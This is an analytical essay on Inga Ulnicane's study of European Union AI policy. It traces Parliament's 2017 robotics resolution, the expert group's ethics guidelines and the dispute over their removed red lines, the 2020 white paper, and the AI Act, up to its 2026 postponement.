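# Inga Ulnicane on European Union AI Policy, Ethics and Regulation

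## Ulnicane's questions and the two accounts of European power

Inga Ulnicane is an assistant professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. She studies technology policy, and before she turned to AI she wrote about how European countries pool their research efforts. Her earlier posts were at universities in Latvia, the Netherlands, Austria and Britain, according to CSaP's *Dr Inga Ulnicane*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. She has also written commissioned reports for the European Parliament and the European Commission. In the Human Brain Project, a very large neuroscience programme that the EU funded from 2013, she chaired the working group on dual use, meaning civilian research that someone could turn to military or harmful ends. (In *Governance of dual-use research in the EU*, which covers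 her first two years there, she describes herself as co-chair.)

Ulnicane's main work on EU AI policy is a handbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* (Ulnicane, 2022). She notes that by early 2020 at least 50 countries had an AI strategy or were preparing one, and that a 2019 review had found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. EU officials said their approach would differ from the American and Chinese ones because it would rest on European values. Ulnicane asked whether the EU puts its values or its market first, and found that its documents closely intertwine the two.

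Ulnicane presented early versions of the chapter at a workshop in Lyon in 2019 and at two online conferences in 2020, and published it on 28 February 2022 in *The Routledge Handbook of European Integrations*. Three grants from Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme, paid for the research through the Human Brain Project. The EU therefore funded a study of its own policy, which Ulnicane discloses. She criticises the Commission enough that it would be hard to argue the funding made her assessment favourable. If it influenced the chapter, it more likely did so through the choice of question. A scholar inside EU-funded work on responsible innovation will naturally ask how well the EU lives up to its values, and perhaps less naturally whether it needs an AI policy at all.

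### Who makes EU policy, and which documents bind anyone

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. Citizens elect the European Parliament directly, while the Council of the EU represents the 27 national governments. For most laws, these two bodies have equal say and must agree on one text, as the European Commission's *Adopting EU law* explains. The similarly named European Council is a separate body, made up of the heads of state and government. It steers policy but does not legislate. In October 2017, it invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI.

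The European Parliament is unusual for an elected assembly because, with few exceptions, it cannot propose laws. It can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline. Members complain about this limit in the Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*.

Much of what these bodies publish is not law. Resolutions, communications and white papers are not on the treaty's list of legal acts. *Atypical acts*, a guide on the EU's official law site, EUR-Lex, describes them as instruments that grew out of practice and have mostly political uses. Parliament states its positions in resolutions. The Commission generally presents new policy programmes in communications, and it uses white papers to start debate on detailed proposals before any law exists. Commission guidelines often help people interpret legislation already in force. The ethics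 guidelines for AI were further from law, because they came from the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), 52 outside experts whom the Commission had appointed, and there was no AI law yet to interpret.

A regulation is another matter. It binds in its entirety and applies in every member state as soon as it enters into force, without any national law to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*. (A directive binds governments to a result and leaves them to choose the means.)

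Ulnicane builds her account on six documents:

| Date | Document | Issued by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics | Parliament | Asks the Commission to propose a directive |
| April 2018 | Communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" | Commission | Sets out a strategy |
| December 2018 | Communication "Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence" | Commission, with the member states | Lists joint actions |
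| April 2019 | "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" | HLEG | Offers voluntary guidance |
| February 2020 | White paper "On Artificial Intelligence" | Commission | Opens a consultation on regulation |
| April 2021 | Communication "Fostering a European Approach to Artificial Intelligence" | Commission | Presents a proposed regulation and a revised plan |

None of the six documents put a legal duty on a company that builds AI or on an authority that uses it, so nobody could have gone to court over what they said about human dignity. But documents of this sort can have practical effects and arguably legal ones, as Andone and Coman‑Kund point out in *Drafting EU Soft Law Instruments as Persuasive Governance Tools*. The Commission, for example, drew on the ethics guidelines when it wrote the white paper.

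Ulnicane asks how the EU is developing its AI policy, particularly who the main actors are and what ideas they bring. She also asks how the EU positions that policy towards other global powers. She approaches both questions through a long-running debate among scholars of European integration about what kind of power the EU is.

### Normative Power Europe

That argument goes back to the early 1970s, when François Duchêne described the European Community as a "civilian power", strong economically but weak militarily. Hedley Bull replied in 1982 that civilian power depended on the military power of states, and he urged Europe to become more self-sufficient in defence. In *Normative Power Europe*, Manners (2002) objected that both men judged Europe by how closely it resembled a state. He argued that the Cold War had ended because norms collapsed in eastern Europe, not because of force, so norms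 deserved attention as a source of power in their own right. He defines normative power as the ability to shape what other countries regard as normal.

Manners finds five core norms in the EU's treaties, declarations and membership criteria: peace, liberty, democracy, the rule of law, and respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms. He adds four minor norms, which he concedes are "far more contested": social solidarity, anti-discrimination, sustainable development and good governance. The minor norms matter at least as much as the core ones for AI, because biased decisions and lost jobs were among the first worries EU officials raised about it.

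Having norms does not in itself give the EU power, so Manners also explains how they spread. Other regions may copy the EU unprompted, which he calls contagion. The EU can also announce its positions (informational diffusion), build them into membership talks and cooperation agreements (procedural diffusion), attach them to trade and aid (transference), or press them through its representatives abroad (overt diffusion). Whether any of this works depends on what he calls the cultural filter, the process by which people in the receiving country learn, adapt or reject the norm.

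Manners's test case is the death penalty. Ukraine promised to stop executions when it joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, in November 1995, but it carried out 167 in 1996. In June 1998 EU governments adopted guidelines for pressing other countries to abolish the penalty, and in December 1999 they repeated that aim in a common strategy on Ukraine. Ukraine abolished the death penalty in law that month. Manners concludes that EU pressure made the difference, but he infers this largely from the timing, and the Council of Europe had been pushing for abolition all along. He grants that the full effect is hard to measure, and for China and the United States he claims only that the EU helped to make executions an international issue.

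Two features of Manners's account make it harder to apply to AI policy. First, he treats the absence of obvious material gain as a mark of normative power. The EU had nothing to sell by opposing executions and risked friction with important trading partners, but it hopes to profit from AI. Second, he claims that what most shapes the EU's role in the world is "not what it does or what it says, but what it is", and policy documents are things the EU says. Manners also believes that the EU *should* spread its norms, but a scholar can use his concept to describe the EU without accepting that recommendation.

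### Market Power Europe

Chad Damro, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, offered his alternative in 2012. He allows that the EU may have a normative identity but holds that it is "fundamentally a large single market", with strong institutions and interest groups that compete over its rules. Its power comes from what he calls externalisation, in which the EU's internal rules end up governing conduct outside its borders. In *Market Power Europe*, Damro summarises his account by saying that the EU exports its economic, social-market and regulatory policies.

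Suppose a firm in California sells software that ranks job applicants. To sell it in the EU, the firm must meet EU rules, wherever its engineers work. It can build a separate European version or, if that costs too much, bring the whole product up to the European standard, in which case applicants in Brazil are covered by that standard too. The EU's influence here comes from the size of its market and its regulators' ability to enforce the rules, and does not require anyone to share its values. Ulnicane touches on this in a footnote, warning that the Commission's slogan of AI "made in Europe" may mislead, because a lot of AI comes from elsewhere and would still have to comply with European rules when people use it in Europe.

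In Damro's account, organised interest groups compete to shape EU rules. If so, the EU exports whichever rules emerge from that contest in Brussels, whether or not they reflect the values in the treaties.

### What to look for in a document

A reader using Manners's account would search an AI strategy for appeals to the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, plans to promote European principles in international forums, and above all a commitment that would burden European firms. A reader using Damro's account would look instead for conditions of access to the single market, worries that national rules will split that market, investment targets, and signs of lobbying.

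Ulnicane broadly treats ethical frameworks that rest on the Charter as normative power, and regulation, investment and employment policy as market power. This division is reasonable but not neutral. She puts help for workers who lose their jobs to automation on the market side, although social solidarity is one of Manners's minor norms. Regulation is even harder to place, because a rule against discriminatory software is a market rule that also puts anti-discrimination into practice. Manners himself includes the export of Community standards among the ways norms spread, and Sicurelli, who argues the case for Manners in *The EU is a Normative Power in World Politics*, counts regulatory standards themselves as norms.

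So some of the intertwining that Ulnicane reports was bound to appear, because the two concepts themselves overlap. Her finding is still informative, since the documents could have covered ethics and industry in separate chapters with no argument connecting them. But passages that use the language of both ethics and industry are weak evidence of which takes priority. Better evidence comes from cases where a value and a commercial interest conflict, for example over whether to forbid a profitable use of AI, and one of them has to give way.

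### Her evidence and its cut-off date

Ulnicane draws on policy documents, academic literature, media reports and events she attended, including the 2019 and 2020 assemblies of the European AI Alliance. The Commission set up this forum for anyone interested in its AI policy, and it had over 2,700 members in 2019. Ulnicane reads the documents closely in chronological order and judges which elements of the two kinds of power each one contains. She mentions no interviews and no scheme for coding or counting passages.

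The EU's own texts are the best source for what it says it wants and how its officials connect trust in AI to sales of AI. Because the texts span four years, they also show which ideas lasted. Ulnicane quotes them at length, so readers can check her judgments against the wording.

The same texts contain little information about how they were written. A published guideline does not record who asked for a paragraph to be removed, or what a government got in return for its consent. For what happened inside the expert group, Ulnicane relies mainly on newspaper articles by members who were unhappy with the outcome. These are valuable, but they give one side of a negotiation among 52 people. Strategy papers also cannot show whether any AI system became safer or fairer because of them. And by Manners's own definition, showing that the EU *has* normative power over AI would require evidence from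 other countries about what people there have come to regard as normal. Ulnicane is mostly careful here. She writes that the EU "attempts to project itself" as a normative power, and credits it with at most some influence in international forums.

She last updated the chapter in mid-2021, when she called the EU's approach "a moving target". The Commission had proposed the AI Act that April. Her bibliography lists the communication that presented the proposal but not the proposal itself, and she does not analyse its articles. Parliament and the Council were still working on their positions when the handbook came out in February 2022, and the Act became law only in 2024.

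## Values and market aims in EU documents, 2017 to 2019

### Parliament's resolution on robots

The European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the first of Ulnicane's six documents, on 16 February 2017. The text opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. Members also cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, adding that these must apply to designers, producers and operators because nobody can turn them into machine code. Ulnicane connects the tone to the alarm that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other public figures were raising about AI at the time. Most of the text is more sober. Parliament mainly wanted to settle who is liable when a robot causes damage, and it also asked for research funding, attention to jobs, and a European agency for robotics and AI.

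The resolution is best known for suggesting that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots be made "electronic persons", themselves responsible for making good any damage they caused. Under existing law, a victim could claim compensation by tracing the harm to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen it. Parliament worried that there might be no such person when a robot learns and makes its own decisions.

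More than 200 AI and robotics researchers, industry leaders and experts in law and ethics wrote an open letter to the Commission objecting to the proposal in Parliament's resolution to give robots legal personality. According to Ulnicane, they considered it inappropriate on legal and ethical grounds and thought that science fiction and sensational press announcements had led Parliament to overrate even the most advanced robots. The Commission replied that it would develop a comprehensive AI strategy and evaluate existing legislation as part of it. Ulnicane observes that people remember the resolution mostly for this proposal, although many of its other ideas on ethics, employment and regulation reappear in later EU policy.

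Ulnicane treats the ethical framework, which Parliament wanted to base on the values in the EU treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, as the normative element. She counts the call for regulation as market power, together with the passages on investment and employment. A recital (a clause of the preamble) that she does not quote supports the market part of this reading better than her quotations do. In it, Parliament argued that common rules would let firms plan on a European scale and would save the EU from having to "live with standards set by others". This concern is the reverse of Damro's externalisation, since the EU would have to adopt others' rules if it did not export its own.

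### The 2018 strategy and the coordinated plan

In April 2018 the Commission produced its strategy, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018). It had three aims:

- to boost technological and industrial capacity and get companies and public bodies to use AI
- to prepare for social and economic change, mainly through education, training and social protection
- to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the Charter

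Ulnicane finds largely the same normative and market elements here as in the resolution.

The Commission estimated that public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU was €4–5 billion in 2017. It wanted at least €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, then more than €20 billion a year for the following decade. The EU's research programme was to supply about €1.5 billion, or 7.5%, of the €20 billion sought by 2020. The rest had to come from national governments and, mainly, from companies, which the Commission could not order to invest. The Commission therefore had a reason to present ethics as good for business, whether or not its officials thought that was why ethics mattered.

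The coordinated plan followed in December 2018, drawn up by the Commission with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. It contained about 70 joint actions on research, investment, market uptake, skills, data and international cooperation. For example, governments without a national AI strategy were to produce one by mid-2019, and AI and blockchain start-ups were to receive €100 million in 2020. Common European data spaces would pool data in fields such as health under the EU's data protection law.

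The annex to the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists ethics guidelines among its goals, "with a view to set global ethical standards". This ambition is normative in Manners's sense because it concerns what people outside Europe will come to regard as normal. But Ulnicane finds normative and market power closely connected here. The Commission expected investment, which she counts as market power, to help with societal challenges such as climate change, and regulation to protect values.

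### Ethics as a competitive advantage

Ulnicane finds one passage in the annex more troubling than the rest. In it, the Commission argues that a predictable ethical and regulatory framework, with effective safeguards for fundamental rights, is vital for citizens to trust AI and for companies to invest. It adds that leading on ethics, while fostering innovation, "has the potential to become a competitive advantage for European businesses".

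The idea appeared before December, in the European Commission's April strategy, which credited the EU's values-based approach with creating "a competitive edge" right after praising data protection law for building trust. The Council of the European Union's *Coordinated Plan on AI* (2018), a note from the Council's presidency, covered both the plan and the draft ethics guidelines under a title about AI's impact on the competitiveness of EU industry.

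Ulnicane responds by asking whether ethics is being used to support business interests. She leaves the question open and does not analyse the Commission's argument. The Commission reasons that people who trust AI will use more of it, so firms that build trustworthy AI will sell more, and European firms will also win customers abroad if they learn to build it before their rivals do. This argument justifies ethics by its effect on sales, so it would give no reason to keep the safeguards if customers turned out not to care about them.

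It also covers only the harms that buyers notice. When an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the employer is the customer and the applicants are not, so the employer's satisfaction does little for the people the software wrongly rejects. And it gives only weak support to red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be ruled out whatever their benefits, because no firm makes money from a product it may not sell. (A few bans might make the public readier to accept everything else, which would be a commercial case for having some.)

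Still, the Commission can value fundamental rights for their own sake and also recognise that they might have commercial value. Officials who cared about rights may even have mentioned competitiveness to win the support of industry ministries. The plan's wording is consistent with either explanation.

### The expert group and its guidelines

The Commission chose the 52 members of the HLEG through an open selection in 2018. One of them was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them (Metzinger 2019). In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta count lobby associations together with companies and arrive at 26, exactly half. They note that the software company SAP was in effect represented three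 times, by its own AI expert, by the lobby association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told them that industry dominated the group too much, and she found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

The group published a draft in December 2018, and more than 500 organisations and individuals commented on it. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019. According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the final text was due at the Commission on 20 March, so members had less than seven weeks to deal with the comments. The guidelines came out on 8 April.

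Their central idea is human-centric AI, which treats the technology as a means to human well-being and not as an end in itself. To count as trustworthy, AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness has a social side as well as a technical one, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. The guidelines offer advice only on the ethical and robust parts, as the legal scholar Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, points out, and they leave existing law alone. They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Seven requirements are meant to put these into practice:

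1. oversight by people, who keep their own agency
2. safety and technical robustness
3. privacy and sound handling of data
4. transparency
5. fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability

Klöver and Fanta, who are otherwise critical, found the result far more concrete than earlier voluntary codes. For example, it states that developers should assess how a system might affect fundamental rights before they build it.

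Ulnicane reads the guidelines together with the policy and investment recommendations that the HLEG issued on 26 June 2019. The guidelines are normative because they rest on European values. In the recommendations, the group returns to market aims, proposing to put those values into practice through a European single market for trustworthy AI, with suitable regulation and funding.

### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

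On the day the guidelines appeared, Metzinger attacked them in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* under the title "Ethics washing made in Europe". He uses "ethics washing" to mean organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Wagner (2018) had already argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments often see ethics as an easy alternative to rules.

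Metzinger added an inside account. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up the red lines. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. He told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document, and it was. The document instead described autonomous weapons and social scoring as "critical concerns" and replaced the non-negotiable principles with tensions that developers should weigh and record.

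Pachl gave the journalists a similar account, so two members agree on what happened, though both had lost the argument. She said the head of Digitaleurope, an alliance of 65 large companies, had made sure the red lines were removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

The disputes that Klöver and Fanta describe were not simply between industry and ethicists. Bergmann, who helped to write the red lines, worked for a company. The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness, and the objectors whom Klöver and Fanta name were academics. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the section stayed. This episode, which Ulnicane does not mention, weakens any claim that business interests explain everything removed from the guidelines.

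Metzinger also objected to the name "trustworthy AI". In the extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and an unscrupulous government with robust AI will do wrong more effectively. He concludes that the phrase is really about developing future markets. His point about unscrupulous governments would be a good objection to guidelines that asked only for robustness, but the HLEG also asked for lawful and ethical AI. Renaming its seven requirements would not change how useful they are.

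Yet the same article describes the guidelines as the best in the world on their subject. Haggstrom (2019) quotes more of Metzinger's praise in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Metzinger found the legal grounding in European values excellent and the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable, but he thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Haggstrom shared his disappointment, but he is hardly a neutral judge, because he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use.

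Metzinger, the guidelines' best-known critic, did not object in principle to mixing ethics with commerce. When the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked him whether insisting on ethical standards was the wrong direction, he answered that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe a unique selling point in global competition. Ulnicane had been suspicious of the same argument in the coordinated plan.

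### Did the guidelines hold up the law?

There is some evidence that the guidelines delayed work on regulation. The HLEG also had to advise on regulation, but Klöver and Fanta report that it broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time. The pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter legislation.

The idea of red lines returned in the HLEG's June recommendations, less than three months after the guidelines. The group called for a permanent dialogue with affected stakeholders to define them. This is much weaker than the list Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn up, because the passage Ulnicane quotes does not set any red lines. Still, industry had not managed to keep the idea out of the group's work for good.

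Burri makes the best case that the guidelines prepared the way for law. He found that many duties in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act reflect norms from the earlier ethics documents. For instance, the proposal would require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for possible bias, and it would ban social scoring by public authorities. But Burri describes the path from ethics to law as gradual and without clear causes. He also notes that the proposal's main approach, regulating AI according to its risk, was largely absent from the ethics documents.

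Schivatcheva goes further in *The European Union's AI Governance Agenda*, calling the guidelines the foundation of later policy and seeing a consistent "ethics-first" approach in it. Her evidence is mostly that the guidelines came first and that later measures used similar language. Both would also be true if the Commission had wanted a law all along and used the guidelines to introduce it.

This evidence counts against the claim that the guidelines replaced regulation. They may still have delayed it, since nobody knows when a proposal would have come without them. Companies may also have backed voluntary guidelines in the hope of stalling a law, even if they did not succeed.

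Van Maanen (2022) writes in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that some academics see ethics washing as a reason to replace ethics with other tools, while others warn against letting criticism of it become a dismissal of all ethics. Metzinger wanted both binding rules and more ethics. His slides propose spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities. This would have benefited university philosophers, which seems relevant because much of the argument is about who profits from ethics.

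### How to tell which kind of power leads

Ulnicane does not rank the two kinds of power. The tests that follow assess her argument and are not her own. Nearly every document contains both kinds, so evidence is useful only if we would expect to see it if values came first but not if the market did, or the reverse.

The EU uses market language both when it is protecting people and when it is not, so the language alone does not show which it is doing. Niklas and Dencik point out in *European Artificial Intelligence Policy* that many earlier EU policies, including data protection legislation, were motivated more by building a common market than by traditional human rights principles. The data protection legislation still gave Europeans enforceable privacy rights.

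In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament made two conflicting statements about which aims should take priority. It declared that rules on liability, transparency and accountability "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics", which, read literally, puts innovation first. But it also insisted that it must always be possible to reduce a system's computations to a form that humans can understand. Taken literally, this requirement would have kept a large part of machine learning off the market, however profitable it was.

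By 2019 the HLEG was asking only that people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a decisive impact on their lives, which was less than Parliament had asked for. Metzinger complained that talk of "traceability" and "auditability" glossed over the problem. The demand became weaker once companies took part in the drafting, which is what we would expect if market aims took priority. It may also have become weaker because the 2019 group included people who build these systems, who would have known that nobody could deliver what Parliament had asked for.

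The deletion of the red lines is better evidence because a value conflicted directly with a commercial interest, two people who were present describe what happened, and the text shows that the commercial interest prevailed. If values had taken priority, we would expect the EU to have kept at least one commitment that disadvantaged its own firms, without promising extra sales in return. Ulnicane quotes no such commitment from these years.

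This is only slight evidence that market aims outweighed values, because it is a single case and concerns a voluntary document. Keeping the red lines would have cost companies nothing straight away. Industry members fought over the wording anyway, presumably because they expected the Commission to use it when writing a law.

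## From the 2020 white paper to the AI Act

In July 2019, a few weeks after the HLEG's June recommendations, Ursula von der Leyen promised that as president of the Commission she would "put forward legislation" on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. She took office on 1 December, and the Commission published a white paper on 19 February 2020, her 81st day in office. Ulnicane traces the paper to this promise, although a white paper is not legislation. The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* describes what von der Leyen had announced as "a coordinated European approach", without the word "legislation". The Commission did not propose a law until April 2021, nearly 17 months into her term.

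### A risky sector and a risky use

The Commission wanted binding rules for "high-risk" uses of AI and only a voluntary quality label for the rest. A use would normally count as high-risk only if significant risks were likely in its sector and the use itself was also risky. The law would list every such sector. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.

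The Commission's own example is a hospital that uses AI only to schedule appointments. Healthcare is a risky sector, so the system meets the first condition, but it fails the second because a flaw in the schedule will not normally do enough harm to justify legislation. The supplier would have no new duties, though existing rules such as data protection law would still apply. If the hospital let the same software decide which patients a doctor sees first, a mistake could delay treatment for a heart attack. The Commission gave risk of injury or death as one sign of a risky use, so the supplier would then have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight.

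The sector condition would also have excluded harmful uses in sectors that were not on the list, so the Commission made exceptions. Recruitment software, such as programs that rank job applicants, would always count as high-risk. So would remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by their faces. These are two of the most disputed uses of AI, and the need for exceptions suggests that sectors were a poor way to sort them.

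### "Nothing but a fig leaf"

Ulnicane finds market power strongly present in the white paper because it focuses on investment and regulation. She adds that the Commission "claims" to ground this approach in values and fundamental rights. Because she counts regulation as market power, the first document to outline binding rules would inevitably look more commercial than voluntary guidelines, even if the rules protected people better.

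The Commission's stated reasons support Ulnicane more. It repeated its argument that trust would speed up the use of AI, and added that differing national laws would hinder companies selling across the single market. It did call building trust "a policy objective in itself", but then immediately said that trust would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and companies the certainty to innovate.

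Metzinger was again among the critics. In April 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and fellow member of the HLEG, published *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background. They reported that the Commission had written the white paper without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results. The Commission had not even sent them a copy, so they learned of the contents from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

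Their account of how the Commission treated the group is specific and first-hand. Their claim that it had purged the paper of ethics is less convincing. The HLEG's requirements on human oversight, robustness, data, transparency and non-discrimination all reappear among the proposed legal duties. What has no counterpart there is the well-being of society and the environment. Metzinger had complained in 2019 that industry was using ethics to put off regulation, and here the Commission was proposing to turn much of the ethics into regulation. The two philosophers gave it some credit for this: they called mandatory checks before a system goes on sale the strongest proposal in the paper. (They also regretted that the Commission had ignored the HLEG's call for 720 professorships in AI ethics.)

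They were most persuasive about the test for high risk. They argued that software moves easily between sectors and its risks change over time, so anything the law did not clearly classify as high-risk could enter Europe and cause harm where no one expected it. They had the impression that the Commission wanted to be tough on some public sectors, such as health, while leaving the private sector alone.

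### Ulnicane on the 2021 proposal

Ulnicane says little about the proposed AI Act beyond reporting its publication, but she lists what the success of the Act and of the EU's wider AI goals would depend on. The EU institutions would have to compromise with each other, every member state would have to act, and public bodies and companies would have to invest. The interests of big business would also have to be balanced against those of civil society, including vulnerable and marginalised groups. She adds that it would matter whether AI policy served commitments such as the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme.

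These conditions would apply to almost any ambitious EU law, and Ulnicane does not say what a fair balance between the interests would look like. But her point about member states turned out to be important, because many governments were late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. These delays became one of the official reasons for postponing the Act's main duties in 2026.

### What became law

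The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission had dropped the two-part test in its 2021 proposal, and Parliament and the Council also left it out of the final law. Under the Act, AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as in robot-assisted surgery, or if its use is listed in the Act's third annex. The Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The Commission can add uses to the list, which partly addresses the worry about risks that change.

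The white paper's second condition partly survives in the Act as an exemption. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The hospital's appointment system would probably not face the high-risk duties under the Act either, since booking visits is not on the list and does not affect a machine's safety.

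Makers of high-risk AI must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. They must also show that a system complies before they sell it. For most uses on the list, including CV-ranking software, the maker carries out this assessment itself, although authorities can inspect the system later. Only the biometric systems on the list can require an outside assessor.

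The Act bans some practices outright. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime (when the prediction rests only on profiling)
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- reading emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
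- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases

Parliament and the Council also added rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Neither the white paper nor the 2021 proposal contained these rules. Sorting AI by use does not work well for a model with thousands of possible uses. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for these risks, reduce them, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

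The Act rests mainly on the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for the single market. Ulnicane could cite this as evidence for market power, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power to do so, and they contain no general power to protect people from harmful software. Lawmakers who cared only about rights would still have had to write much of the Act as a market law.

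### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on the list and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. That was six days before the first deadline. The timetable is now as follows:

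| Type of AI | Example | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most prohibited practices | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list | CV-ranking software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
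| High-risk AI in regulated products | Surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI for making non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | "Nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The transparency duties cover products that talk to people, generate content or read emotions, whether or not they are high-risk, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The one exception gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August four more months to start marking what those systems produce. The duties are fairly cheap and also popular. In a Eurobarometer survey that Ulnicane cites, 80% of respondents wanted to know when a digital service uses AI.

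The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. Technical standards, which set out in detail how companies can comply, were late, and so were the national authorities. Lawmakers judged that keeping the old date would raise costs too much. They also said they were simplifying the Act "without reducing the level of protection". This claim is hard to accept for the delay of at least 16 months. Someone whom biased software rejects for a job in early 2027 can still use discrimination and data protection law, but cannot rely on the duties that Parliament and the Council had promised for August 2026.

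The delay will also have effects after 2027. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that is on the market before they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Selling one unit before the start date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A firm could therefore launch its CV-ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the requirements, provided it made no significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Since companies tend to update AI products often, the exemption may not last long in most cases, but the delay gave them 16 more months to qualify for it.

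Other changes reduced what the Act requires. Employers that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, only to take measures to support their learning. Machinery is now mostly covered by its own safety law instead of the Act, and the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. The Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would not have amended the machinery law, so this concession came from Parliament and the Council.

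By contrast, the new ban forbids selling or using AI to produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the ban if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop them. The lawmakers acknowledge that this interferes with the freedom to conduct a business, and they justify it by human dignity and the protection of women and children, without claiming that it will increase sales. The documents of 2017 to 2019 lacked this kind of commitment. The ban was easy to adopt, though, because few respectable companies would want to defend nudification apps and large developers had their own reasons to block such images.

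### Two red lines, five years on

Metzinger helped to draft red lines that the HLEG dropped in 2019. Two of them, on social scoring and lethal autonomous weapons, are a rough test of the Act.

The Act now bans rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context in which the data was collected. The Commission had proposed this ban on social scoring only for public authorities, but Parliament and the Council extended it to companies, so the lobbying of 2019 did not settle the matter. Again, European firms probably gave up little, because the Act treats ordinary credit scoring, which is a real business, as high-risk rather than banning it.

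The Act does not, however, apply to autonomous weapons or other AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Ulnicane had objected to the same gap in the white paper. On its first page, the Commission announced that it would not discuss military AI, and gave no reason. Yet in a footnote a few pages later, it wrote that the future European Defence Fund would pay for AI research, and that these projects "should be synchronized" with the EU's civilian AI programmes. Ulnicane calls it questionable to leave the subject out of a public consultation just as the EU was starting to fund it. Coeckelbergh and Metzinger went further and asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence that it had. They pointed out that in 2018 Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 for a resolution calling for talks on a treaty to ban autonomous weapons.

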